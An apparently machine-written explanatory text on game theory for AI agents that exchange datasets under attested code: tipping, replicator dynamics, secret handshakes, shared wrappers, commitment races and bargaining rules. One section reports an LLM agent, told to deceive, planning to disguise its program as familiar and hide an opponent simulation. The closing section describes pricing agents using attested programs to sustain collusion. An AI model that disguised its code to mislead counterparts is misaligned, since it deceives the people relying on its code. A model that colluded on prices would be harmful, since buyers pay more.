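Economists have studied the same problem in products that are worth more when other people use compatible ones. In *Systems Competition and Network Effects* (1994), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro used "tipping" for one system's tendency to pull away from its rivals once it has an early lead.

A sponsor, meaning a company that owns a technology and will pay to promote it, can give that technology an early edge. In a 1986 paper, Katz and Shapiro showed that a sponsored technology may win even when it is inferior. Suppose 10% of owners use a sponsor's file and the other 90% use a rival file. Users of the sponsored file average 0.2 per exchange and users of the rival average 1.8, so the sponsor has to pay its users more than 1.6 per exchange to attract others. The gap shrinks as owners switch and disappears when each file has half of them.

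A large hosting company may effectively choose the standard without paying anything. If it runs 60% of all agents and loads the same file into each, an outsider gets at least 1.2 on average by loading that file and at most 0.8 with any other. Similarly, Sun and colleagues describe how a mediator can effectively dictate which equilibrium agents reach if they rely on it to prove how the others learned to behave.

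Owners can also choose one at a time and in public. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed this in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). The last owner will match the others, the one before knows this, and so on back to the first, who can pick any file and expect everyone to follow. By the same reasoning, a group will move from an old standard to a better one if everyone knows that everyone would gain. If owners aren't sure of each other's preferences, they may all wait, even though each would have followed if another had gone first. The argument also leaves out losses during the changeover, which made the first owner to install version 2 worse off.

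In a 1988 paper, *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner compared negotiating in a committee with choosing a standard and hoping that others follow. The committee took longer but was more likely to produce agreement, and it did better overall even after counting the delay. A mixture, in which the sides kept negotiating but either could commit publicly at any time, did better still.

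As a rough example, suppose B makes ten exchanges a day, so B's owner loses 20 for each day without a match. A committee takes 30 days to agree on a file and always succeeds. If the agents instead choose independently between two files, they have an even chance of matching immediately, but nobody can change files afterwards. Over N days, B's owner gains 20(N − 30) with the committee and an average of 10N with independent choice, so the committee is better if the agents will trade for more than 60 days.

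Trading owners can replace a file in minutes, so a wrong first choice does much less harm than in this case. The delay in Farrell and Saloner's committee also arises because each side prefers its own standard and holds out for it. Owners who have no preference should accept the first proposal anyone makes.

### Growing among defectors

A standard can also spread without anyone choosing it, if owners copy whichever program earns the most. Suppose a share x of a large population runs one exact-copy program and the rest always defect. Each copy gets 2 when it meets another copy and 0 when it meets a defector, so copies average 2x while defectors average 0. The copies therefore do better whenever x is above zero, as Howard's two MIRRORs did among eight defectors.

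The spread is slow at first because copies rarely meet. In the standard model of such a process, called replicator dynamics, a program's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. Here that gives

dx/dt = x(2x − 2x²) = 2x²(1 − x).

Under this equation, the copies take about ten times as long to reach half of the population from 1% as they do from 10%. They also need a minimum share of the population to cover their running costs. If TEE hosting costs an owner 0.02 per exchange, copies beat defectors only when 2x is greater than 0.02, so x must be above 1%.

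Robson (1989), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, named the general argument the "secret handshake". He considered games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, some with lower payoffs than others. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers can't displace it once nearly everyone uses it. A mutant can break up a population stuck on a worse strategy if it carries a signal that doesn't lower its payoff and looks for that signal in others. It plays the better strategy with fellow mutants and the incumbents' strategy with incumbents, which don't respond to the signal, so it loses nothing against them.

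This works because the incumbents treat the mutant no worse than each other. Exact-copy incumbents do treat a mutant worse, so a few copies of a better file die out among them, as Howard's newcomers do among the MIRRORs.

Suppose that copies of a better program get 2 from each other, copies of an older one get 1.5, and a mismatch gives both 0. If the better program has a share p and the older one has the rest, the better program grows when

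2p > 1.5(1 − p), or p > 1.5/3.5 ≈ 0.43.

Below 43% it shrinks. Raising its reward to 10 lowers the threshold to 1.5/11.5, about 13%, but no finite reward lowers it to zero.

Defectors don't change this threshold if we measure it only among owners who use one of the two programs. In a population with 60% defectors, 25% on the older program and 15% on the better one, the older program earns an average of 0.375 and the better one 0.30. Both programs gain share from the defectors, but the better one has only 37.5% of the two programs' combined owners, so it falls further behind and eventually loses. The program that spreads first therefore has a considerable advantage.

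### Why a handshake needs attestation

In the dataset exchange, an ordinary handshake would fail soon after it succeeded. Suppose a share h of agents give a signal and cooperate with anyone else who gives it. A share m are mimics, which give the signal and defect, and the rest defect without signalling. On average,

handshakers get 2h − m

mimics get 3h.

Mimics outscore handshakers by h + m at every mixture. With 50% handshakers and 10% mimics, for example, handshakers average 0.9 and mimics 1.5. Mimics multiply until hardly any handshakers are left to exploit, and the population returns to defecting.

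Robson's abstract concerns games where this need not happen, because cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator and a mimic gains nothing by defecting. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is not such a game, because its only stable strategy is to defect.

If the attested measurement is complete, a mimic can show the right measurement only by loading the real program, which cooperates. This keeps out mimics like Howard's green-beard mutants as long as the hardware remains secure. Once owners can easily forge matches, the calculation above applies again.

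### Simulated populations

Duclaux and colleagues also ran replicator dynamics on the eight programs from their similarity experiments, which form their main library. The library includes DUPOC, CupodBot, the program that always defects, one that always cooperates, and TitForTatBot, which simulates its opponent against the program that always cooperates and copies the result. They drew 1,000 starting populations at random.

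All 1,000 runs ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. DUPOC survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%. In 955 runs it shared the population with both TitForTatBot and the program that always cooperates. None of these three has an advantage once the other programs are gone, since they all cooperate with one another and earn 2.

They do need DUPOC, which each player uses with probability at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium of this library. When that probability is exactly 1/9, the program that always cooperates has probability 2/3 and TitForTatBot has 2/9. A defector would then get 3 × 2/3 = 2, the same as the cooperators, so a higher probability of unconditional cooperation would make defecting profitable. A population of exact copies can't drift toward unconditional cooperation, because a program that always cooperates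 has a different text and gets −1 whenever it meets one of the copies.

The result held up fairly well when the researchers changed the library.

| Programs | Starting populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Main library of eight | 100% |
| Without CupodBot | 100% |
| With two "troll" programs added | 97.5% |
| With the trolls and two more proof-based programs | 100% |
| Main library, other answer to the open problem about proof lengths | 95.9% |

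Each troll recognises one standard program by its exact text and punishes it by defecting. It cooperates with every other program, so the troll that targets DUPOC cooperates even with the program that always defects, which gives that defector a payoff of 3. With the trolls added, 23 populations were still defecting when the simulation stopped. By then DUPOC was so rare that it almost never met a copy of itself. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies start slowly for the same reason.

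The transparency thresholds from the experiments with partial information mattered here too. Below each threshold, no population reached full cooperation, and at or above it every population did.

None of the four libraries contains CliqueBot, which the paper uses only as an example, but its likely effect can be worked out from the programs' definitions. CliqueBot defects against each of the eight programs in the main library and gets the same payoff as the program that always defects. It also gets 2 from its own copies, so it would overtake the defector wherever both were present. It would compete with DUPOC as well, since the two defect against each other. In a population with 60% CliqueBots and 40% DUPOCs, CliqueBots average 1.2 and DUPOCs 0.8. Some starting populations would therefore probably settle on CliqueBot and others on DUPOC, with full cooperation in either case.

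### What language models wrote

Researchers wrote the rules of all those programs in advance. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models to write the programs themselves. In the main experiment, two agents running Kimi K2 each submitted a Python program that received the other's source code. The programs played ten moves of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in each of ten rounds, and between rounds the agents saw the results and rewrote their code. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive when it helped.

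The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round and much less after that, when simple variants of tit-for-tat took over. A GPT-4o judge classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program, so the agents were still adapting. They adapted between rounds instead of writing programs that read the opponent's code during play. Agents that trade only once can't do this, because they have no earlier moves or results to learn from.

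In another game, where two players collect coins on a grid, one agent with instructions to deceive planned something close to a mimic. It planned to copy the opponent's helper functions so that its own code would look "harmless and familiar", and to hide a simulation of the opponent behind bland function names. This could fool a program that cooperates when code looks familiar, but not one that requires an exact match.

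Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether models could cooperate by comparing code without agreeing on a file. They call exact matching "characteristically fragile", so they asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that looked for similarity instead. In each of ten runs, two copies of the model wrote their programs separately and played 20 moves. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation.

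Code comparison may not explain much of the high rate of cooperation between these programs, which weren't written to match. The prompt suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit-for-tat if the comparison was inconclusive, and two programs that did this without comparing code would also cooperate nearly all the time. It also suggested counting words such as "COOPERATE" in the opponent's code, which a defector could easily add. The experiment paired similar programs with each other and didn't include an opponent written to fool them.

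Models could also help owners choose a standard by reading the candidates. The same researchers gave models 239 human-written strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten moves against a program that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% with every name scrambled. Newer models probably do better, but an error rate of one in six is too high for approving a file that every owner will run. These strategies also weren't written to deceive a reader, as a defector meant for an approved list would be.

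### Standardising a wrapper instead of an agent

Owners have good reasons to want different agents. Ten popular models, ten prompts and ten sets of tools would give 1,000 combinations, so two owners choosing independently at random would match once in 1,000 times. They could agree on a single combination, but each would have to give up the model they preferred and coordinate again whenever the agreed model changed.

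The short piece of fixed code that compares measurements and sends the dataset is much easier to share. Call it a wrapper. Each agent tells its wrapper whether it wants to trade, and the wrapper delivers only if both agents said yes and the two wrappers match. The owners' choice then looks like this:

| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A says no | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

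Saying yes is never worse for A than saying no and is sometimes better, so A doesn't have to predict B's decision or read B's model. A can no longer get 3 by defecting, because no combination of answers leads to a one-sided delivery.

In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras proves a result of this kind in Lean for agents whose inner workings nobody can read. Each agent attests "cooperate" or "defect" through a binding wrapper. Attesting "cooperate" is then never worse than attesting "defect", and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium that the players can't improve on together. The proof also covers a version with any number of players.

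However, the theorem is about stag hunts, not the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, and agents defect mainly because they fear that the other side will, so A has no reason to escape the wrapper once it knows that B will cooperate. But in the dataset exchange, A would gain 1 by escaping, so the calculation in the table holds only if the wrapper controls the dataset and the session key and the model can't get around it.

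The proof also depends on a trusted source of attestations. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* presents a closely related proof whose only trust assumption is that an attestation faithfully reflects what the agent intends. Each build of the software checks the logical axioms behind all 56 of its definitions and theorems, and fails if they change. That protects the proof from a careless update, but no such check can establish that the assumption is true of a real machine. Ondras only sketches how TEE attestation might satisfy it.

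*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for another verified system. Users of that system have to trust Lean's small proof checker, the definitions, and a declared list of deployment assumptions, but not the whole agent. For trading owners, that list would include the assumptions that the measurements are complete and the hardware is unbroken.

*An External Verifier Contract for Agent Authorization Decisions* (Kondoju, 2026) proposes standardising even less, fixing only the messages between a program about to act for an agent and a separate verifier. The program sends one request containing a proof, and the verifier answers "allow" or "deny". The proposal is one person's draft, not an adopted internet standard. It would let owners plug in different verifiers, but these would have different measurements, so owners would still need to keep an approved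 list.

| What the owners share | What each can still choose | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole agent | Almost nothing | Both sides run the same model, prompt and tools |
| A wrapper | Model, prompt and tools | Both sides use the same code to make the delivery |
| Only the message format | All of these and the verifier | Nothing about the code behind the messages |

A shared wrapper makes coordination easier because owners have fewer reasons to write their own, and a few hundred lines that rarely change need fewer coordinated updates than a model does. Two groups could still publish rival wrappers that reject each other. Everyone also depends on the same code, so a flaw that lets a host replace the outgoing file would expose every owner at once, whatever model each runs.

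## Bargaining over the terms the standard program fixes

Each owner gains 2 from a wrapper that swaps their datasets, so neither minds which version they both use. But some deals also require the owners to divide the gains. Suppose a customer offers the owners of A and B a joint job that needs both datasets. One owner has to lead and earns 3, while the other earns 1. Program X makes A's owner the leader, and program Y makes B's owner the leader. If the two owners load different programs, neither sends its dataset and they don't get the job.

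| | B loads X | B loads Y |
|---|---|---|
| A loads X | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A loads Y | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Two copies of X form a program equilibrium, and so do two copies of Y. Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows both but gives no basis for choosing between them. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this a bargaining problem, because both players want a deal but each prefers a different one.

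In another equilibrium, both owners choose at random. If B's owner loads Y with probability q, A's owner expects 3(1 − q) from loading X and q from loading Y. These are equal when q = 3/4. By the same calculation, A's owner loads X with probability 3/4. The owners both load their own favourite with probability 9/16 and both load the other's favourite with probability 1/16, so the files mismatch with probability 5/8. Each owner's expected payoff is only 0.75.

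A third program, Coin, does much better. Each of its two copies draws a random number inside its TEE, and they exchange the results. If the sum is even, they act as X. Otherwise they act as Y, so each owner gets 2 on average. An owner who loses the toss could cut the connection, but would then get 0 instead of 1, as long as the other owner refuses to toss again.

Coin is still only a third file to argue about, since A's owner would rather have X and B's owner would rather have Y.

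### When nearly agreeing counts as disagreeing

In ordinary haggling, two people whose demands add up to less than the total can make a deal. If A's owner would settle for 1.9 and B's owner for 2, they can share the 4 available.

The exact-copy rule removes this slack. Suppose A's owner loads Coin, which gives each side 2, and B's owner loads a version that picks X 55% of the time, which gives A's owner 2.1 and B's owner 1.9. Each owner offers the other more than the other asked for, but both get 0 because the hashes differ.

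An approved list helps only partly. If A runs X, B runs Y and each accepts the other's program, they have agreed to work together, but each expects to do so on its own terms. The programs need another rule to decide whose terms apply, and the owners have to agree on that rule too.

### Committing first

A's owner could publish X's hash and give a service the key to A's dataset, with the service set to release the key only to X. B's owner would then get 1 by loading X and 0 by loading anything else, so B's owner would load X and A's owner would get 3.

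If a program can divide the 4 in any proportion, A's owner could publish a file that leaves B's owner 0.1. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which one learning agent proposed contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from coordination. They expect agents to compete to move first, for example by jamming a network so that nobody sees a rival's commitment. They also note that operators who order entries on a blockchain profit from seeing other people's transactions early. Such an operator could help decide which of two hashes came first.

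If B's owner commits to Y before A's owner commits to X, the payoffs reverse, so each owner has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this race among "consequentialists", agents that choose actions solely by their expected consequences. Such an agent takes the payoff of 1 on offer, even if its options are poor because somebody bullied it. Kokotajlo warns that committing too soon can be disastrous, though he describes his claims as weakly held.

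To see how the race can end, suppose each owner either waits or commits now without seeing what the other does. If both wait, they will agree on Coin.

| | B commits to Y | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to X | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is the game of Chicken. If B's owner commits with probability r, committing gives A's owner 3(1 − r) and waiting gives 2 − r, so committing is better when r is below 1/2. In the mixed equilibrium, each owner commits half the time and expects 1.5. Both commit a quarter of the time, and then they lose the job.

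Letting the programs read each other doesn't prevent this. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example with the same payoffs, in which two AI assistants choose a meeting time. Each owner believes that the other will probably submit a program that yields to any program that insists on its own time. The best reply to such a program is one that always insists, so both owners submit that and both get 0. Game theorists call this combination of sensible choices and mistaken beliefs a subjective equilibrium.

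B's owner could discourage A's owner from committing to X by publishing a launcher that responds to that commitment by loading X only 60% of the time. A's owner then expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from insisting on X, less than the 2 from Coin. If A's owner insists anyway, B's owner averages 0.6, which is worse than giving in but better than the 0 from always refusing. This works only if A's owner sees the launcher before committing.

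Another option is a waiting period, in which each owner publishes a commitment that binds only after a week, then decides whether to confirm it after seeing what the other has published. The owners may still race each other in the last few minutes.

The online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent could escape outside influence by not simulating its rival until it had committed. In April 2025, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw in that argument. The essay still claims that its proposal can keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating. Under the exact-copy rule, if each owner commits to a file that gives that owner 2.1, their claims exceed the total of 4 by only 0.2, but they lose all 4.

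### Rules for dividing the gain

The owners could agree on a rule before they discuss any particular program, and bargaining theory has several candidates. Let u_A and u_B be the owners' payoffs from a deal, and let d_A and d_B be their disagreement payoffs, which they get if the programs don't match.

- The Nash rule maximises (u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B), the product of the two gains.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each owner the same fraction of the largest gain that owner could have hoped for.
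- The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller of the two gains.
- The utilitarian rule maximises u_A + u_B.

A program that picks X with probability p and Y otherwise gives A's owner 1 + 2p and B's owner 3 − 2p. With disagreement payoffs of 0, the Nash rule maximises (1 + 2p)(3 − 2p), which gives p = 1/2, a fair coin toss. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give the same result. Every mixture of X and Y totals 4, so all values of p are equally good under the utilitarian rule.

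Stastny and colleagues argue that symmetric games like this one are the easier kind of bargaining problem. If swapping the owners' names leaves the game unchanged, any rule that ignores names can treat the owners alike.

Now suppose that another company will pay A's owner 1 if the joint job does not go ahead, so the disagreement payoffs become 1 and 0. The Nash rule maximises 2p(3 − 2p), so p = 3/4 and the owners get 2.5 and 1.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule keeps the owners' gains in the same ratio as their largest possible gains, which are 2 for A's owner and 3 for B's. This requires 2p/(3 − 2p) = 2/3, so p = 0.6 and the owners get 2.2 and 1.8.

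The last column of the table uses an example from Stastny and colleagues in which the two programs pay (4, 1) and (2, 2).

| Rule | X and Y, no outside offer | X and Y, A's owner has an offer of 1 | Programs pay (4, 1) and (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2, 2 | 2.5, 1.5 | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2, 2 | 2.2, 1.8 | 3, 1.5 |
| Egalitarian | 2, 2 | 2.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Utilitarian | Any mixture | Any mixture | 4, 1 |

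### Disagreeing about the rule

With the outside offer, A's owner might load a Nash file that picks X 75% of the time, while B's owner loads a Kalai-Smorodinsky file that picks X 60% of the time. Their hashes differ, so A's owner takes the outside offer of 1 and B's owner gets 0. Each owner would have done better by loading the other's file.

Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It is hard to resolve by argument because each rule lacks some property that people find reasonable. Under the Nash rule, an owner can end up with less even though every possible outcome has improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule avoids that, but removing an option that nobody chose can change its result. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules compare one owner's payoffs directly with another's, so changing the units of B's payoffs can change which program is chosen.

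The researchers tested the problem on learning agents. Agents trained separately typically cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where only one outcome looks like cooperation. In repeated games with a conflict like the one in the table's last column, they did slightly worse with partners that followed the same rule and much worse with those that followed a different one. Some agents also treated a partner's different standard of fairness as cheating and punished it.

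The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable rules. When an agent noticed that its partner was following a different rule, it picked again from its set. Coordination failed only when the two sets had no rule in common.

Accepting more than one file can leave an owner worse off, however. If A's owner accepts both the Nash file and the Kalai-Smorodinsky file and B's owner accepts only the second, they use the second, and A's owner gets 2.2 instead of 2.5. Owners who expect flexible counterparts therefore have a reason to accept only the file they prefer. The learning agents could adjust over many rounds, but two programs that compare hashes only once cannot.

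### Improving on disagreement without settling it

The owners can sometimes avoid the worst outcome without agreeing on who should win. In 2021, Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that makes nobody worse off and can make somebody better off, however the players would otherwise have played. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties about to fight over territory, who could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting it equals its chance of winning the war.

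In the example of X and Y, suppose the owners agree to take a smaller job, worth 1 to each, whenever their files differ. If they still chose as in the mixed equilibrium, their files would differ with probability 5/8, so each would expect 0.75 + 5/8 = 1.375 instead of 0.75.

But the smaller job also changes their incentives. Giving way now earns A's owner 1 whatever B does, while insisting on X earns either 1 or 3. Both owners will therefore insist, and each will get 1. That is still better than 0.75, but most of the expected improvement is lost.

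*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this by keeping the incentives the same. The owners play a *token game*, in which they announce symbols instead of loading programs, and they commit in advance to what they will do for each pair of symbols. Each owner's payoff v becomes mv + b, where m is positive. This only rescales and shifts the payoffs, so the owners should play the new game like the old one.

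Their results rule out such an improvement for X and Y alone. Both programs already produce the maximum total of 4, so raising one owner's payoff would lower the other's. Each owner's payoffs of 3 and 1 must therefore stay the same. A straight-line rule mv + b leaves both numbers unchanged only if m = 1 and b = 0, so the 0 stays the same too. Payments between the owners don't change this result.

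Selling a bet to an outsider does help:

1. The owners commit to doing the job even if their symbols conflict. In that case, they pay all 4 to whoever holds the bet, so each still gets 0 from the job.
2. They sell the bet before they play and split the price equally.
3. They announce their symbols and act on the result.

A buyer who expects conflict 5/8 of the time should value the bet at 4 × 5/8 = 2.5. If the buyer pays that much, each owner gets 1.25 in advance and averages 0.75 from the job, for a total of 2. This matches the average from Coin, even though the owners never agreed on who should lead.

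Their incentives stay the same because the 1.25 doesn't depend on what they announce. The buyer must have no influence over the owners' choices, and neither owner may commit to a symbol before the sale. The owners also shouldn't learn anything from the price, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest keeping the money in escrow until afterwards. After a conflict, both owners would gain by cancelling the contract, so the attested code has to make the payment itself.

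### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues build the improvement into the programs. Each program has a default, which says how it would otherwise have played, and a proposal for what to do if the defaults clash:

```
RenegotiationBot(other):
    if other is not a RenegotiationBot:
        return default(other)
    outcome = result of my default against other's default
    if my proposal for outcome == other's proposal for outcome:
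        return my part of the proposal
    else:
        return my part of outcome
```

If A's default always chooses X and B's always chooses Y, the outcome is (0, 0). If both programs propose Coin after a mismatch, they toss the coin and each averages 2. But the owners can still disagree, now over the proposals instead of the programs. If one program proposes (2, 2) and the other proposes (2.2, 1.8), they return to (0, 0).

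A second algorithm lets each program name a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap. The rule has to be efficient, meaning that no other outcome in the overlap is better for one owner and no worse for the other than the one it picks. Owners have to coordinate on this rule, but they don't need to bargain over it, because each can adjust its program's set to compensate.

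Each program can also vary its set according to the other program. This matters because an outcome that makes a deal possible with a stubborn counterpart could take the place of a better deal with a generous counterpart.

For X and Y, the argument that the sets will overlap goes like this:

1. A's owner starts with a set that contains only X, and B's owner with one that contains only Y. The sets don't overlap, so both get 0.
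2. A's owner adds every outcome that gives B's owner exactly 1 and A's owner at least 1. These additions never give B's owner more than X already does, so they create no new reason to reject X.
3. B's owner makes the opposite addition, every outcome that gives A's owner exactly 1 and B's owner at least 1.
4. The two sets now share one outcome, (1, 1).

The owners could average (1, 1) by tossing the fair coin and then cancelling the job half the time. This is wasteful, but neither owner had to offer the other more than its own favourite program would have given them.

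In general, the renegotiating programs guarantee each owner at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. The efficient outcomes here run from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so each owner is guaranteed 1. That is more than the mixed equilibrium's average of 0.75, but half of what Coin gives. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the guarantee can't be much higher in general, even with many rounds of renegotiation, because each owner may expect the other to concede nearly everything in the last round, in which case both concede very little.

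The guarantee depends on what the owners believe. Each must be certain of two things:

- A counterpart that doesn't renegotiate will treat a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat that program's default.
- If an owner adds outcomes as in step 2, the counterpart won't respond by changing its own set, except perhaps to include some of the same outcomes.

The proof also assumes that owners choose to renegotiate when doing so doesn't change their expected payoff, and that the selection rule never makes anyone worse off when only better outcomes are added to the overlap.

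The belief about defaults is false if the counterpart accepts only exact copies of itself. If B runs plain X, it cooperates with another copy of plain X but rejects a program that defaults to X and also contains renegotiation code, because the hash is different. A's owner would lose 3 by adding that code.

A hash also doesn't contain the information a RenegotiationBot needs. The program has to recognise that its counterpart renegotiates, extract the counterpart's default, run it against its own default, and work out which outcomes the counterpart would accept. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study a related case in which players can credibly reveal their defaults and commit to actions based on what those defaults would have done.

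Owners could use exact matching for the procedure and readable data for the terms. Both owners would load the same attested wrapper, which contains the renegotiation code. Each would give its copy a default and a set of acceptable outcomes, and the two copies would exchange these over an encrypted channel. The hashes would match even if the owners wanted different terms. The owners would still have to agree on the wrapper, but a wrapper that favours neither side would leave much less to argue about than X or Y.

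### Private values

A's outside offer raised its owner's share under the Nash rule from 2 to 2.5, so A's owner would gain 0.5 by inventing such an offer. B's owner therefore has reason to doubt that an offer exists, even when it does. A's owner could show the offer to prove it is real, but that might reveal the other company's name, and B's owner could then approach that company directly.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyses a more serious example. Two countries may fight over territory. Country 2 could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but they would also discover which of two sites is its weak point. Country 1 wouldn't attack a site at random, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, but it would attack if it knew which site was weak. Country 2 therefore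 keeps the inspectors out, and when country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the two fight even though country 2 is strong.

The proposed solution is a program that reveals private information only to a counterpart committed to revealing its own and carrying out the agreed action. In the example, country 2 would open its sites only if country 1 had committed not to attack them. With such programs, equilibria can reach every efficient outcome in which each player gets at least the payoff the others could limit it to while hiding their information from it. If a player deviates, the others share information among themselves but not with the deviator.

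The first version of the design requires each program to match the expected one exactly. The second extends GroundedFairBot and accepts any program that reveals its information and cooperates when simulated. Like GroundedFairBot, it is slightly exploitable.

Reading a program could expose the information the program is supposed to protect. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private data apart from the code that makes decisions. They also imagine a secure box where copies of the agents inspect each other's full code and report only what the agreed rules permit. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

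A TEE could do something similar for A's outside offer. A's wrapper would read the offer and send B's wrapper only its value. This would keep the company's name private, though B's owner could still work out the value from the terms, since a 75% chance of X under the Nash rule implies an offer of 1. The theory assumes that nobody can disclose false information. Attestation can't establish that an offer is real, so A's wrapper would need to check a signature from the company that made it. Sun and colleagues point out more generally that a credible commitment is only as good as the information supplied to it.

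### Later versions and threats of exclusion

A new version can reopen the whole negotiation. Suppose the owners have settled on X, and version 2 would let them take jobs worth 6 in total and could divide that amount in any proportion. If they can keep using X while they negotiate, their disagreement payoffs are 3 and 1. The Nash rule splits the extra 2 equally, so they get 4 and 2. If X has already left the approved list, their disagreement payoffs are both 0 and they get 3 each.

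B's owner therefore gains 1 per job if X leaves the list before the negotiations, and A's owner gains 1 per job if X stays. Each owner could present its preference as a concern about safety or reliability. The owners could avoid some of this if the first version includes a rule for dividing later gains, agreed before either knows whom the next version will favour.

Control of the list can also give its editors leverage over a single member. Suppose ten owners each make one ordinary dataset exchange with each of the other nine and earn 18. If one member is removed, that member loses 18 and each of the others loses 2. If k members together can remove someone, they lose 2k in total by doing so, so keeping the member on the list is worth 18 + 2k to the two sides combined. If the k members bargain as a group with the threatened member under the Nash rule, the two sides split that gain equally.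 The member is left with 9 + k, and so pays 9 − k to stay.

| Members who must agree to a removal | What the threatened member pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 |

A lone editor can demand the most because the other members bear most of the loss from a removal. This is another reason to require many votes for removals as well as additions. The calculation assumes that both sides bargain on equal terms. An editor who could commit first to removing anyone who refused the demand might get nearly all 18.

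Members can weaken these threats by agreeing in advance on a separate list to use if they are expelled. If three owners do this, each can still earn 4 from the other two after expulsion. That raises their disagreement payoffs and lowers what they would give up to stay.

### Harm to outsiders

None of these payoffs count effects on people outside the group. Suppose A and B are pricing agents for two competing sellers, where cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means undercutting the other. Two copies of CliqueBot would then keep the price high, and buyers would pay more. Sun and colleagues list collusive pricing in online marketplaces and at petrol stations among the harms that poorly coordinated algorithms can do to the public.

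Sellers in an ordinary price-fixing cartel may secretly undercut each other, which gives buyers some protection. Attested programs could remove that protection, because a seller can't switch to a program that undercuts without changing its measurement. CliqueBot's equilibrium holds no matter how much a seller would gain by undercutting a rival that kept its price high.

Disagreements over terms may protect buyers too. If X and Y are two ways of dividing a cartel's profits, sellers who choose independently, as in the mixed equilibrium, fail to form the cartel 5/8 of the time. Coin, renegotiation and bets with outsiders would all help them form it more often. If the sellers published their source code, a competition authority could check it for a price-fixing rule, but sellers who keep the code secret may show outsiders only a hash.
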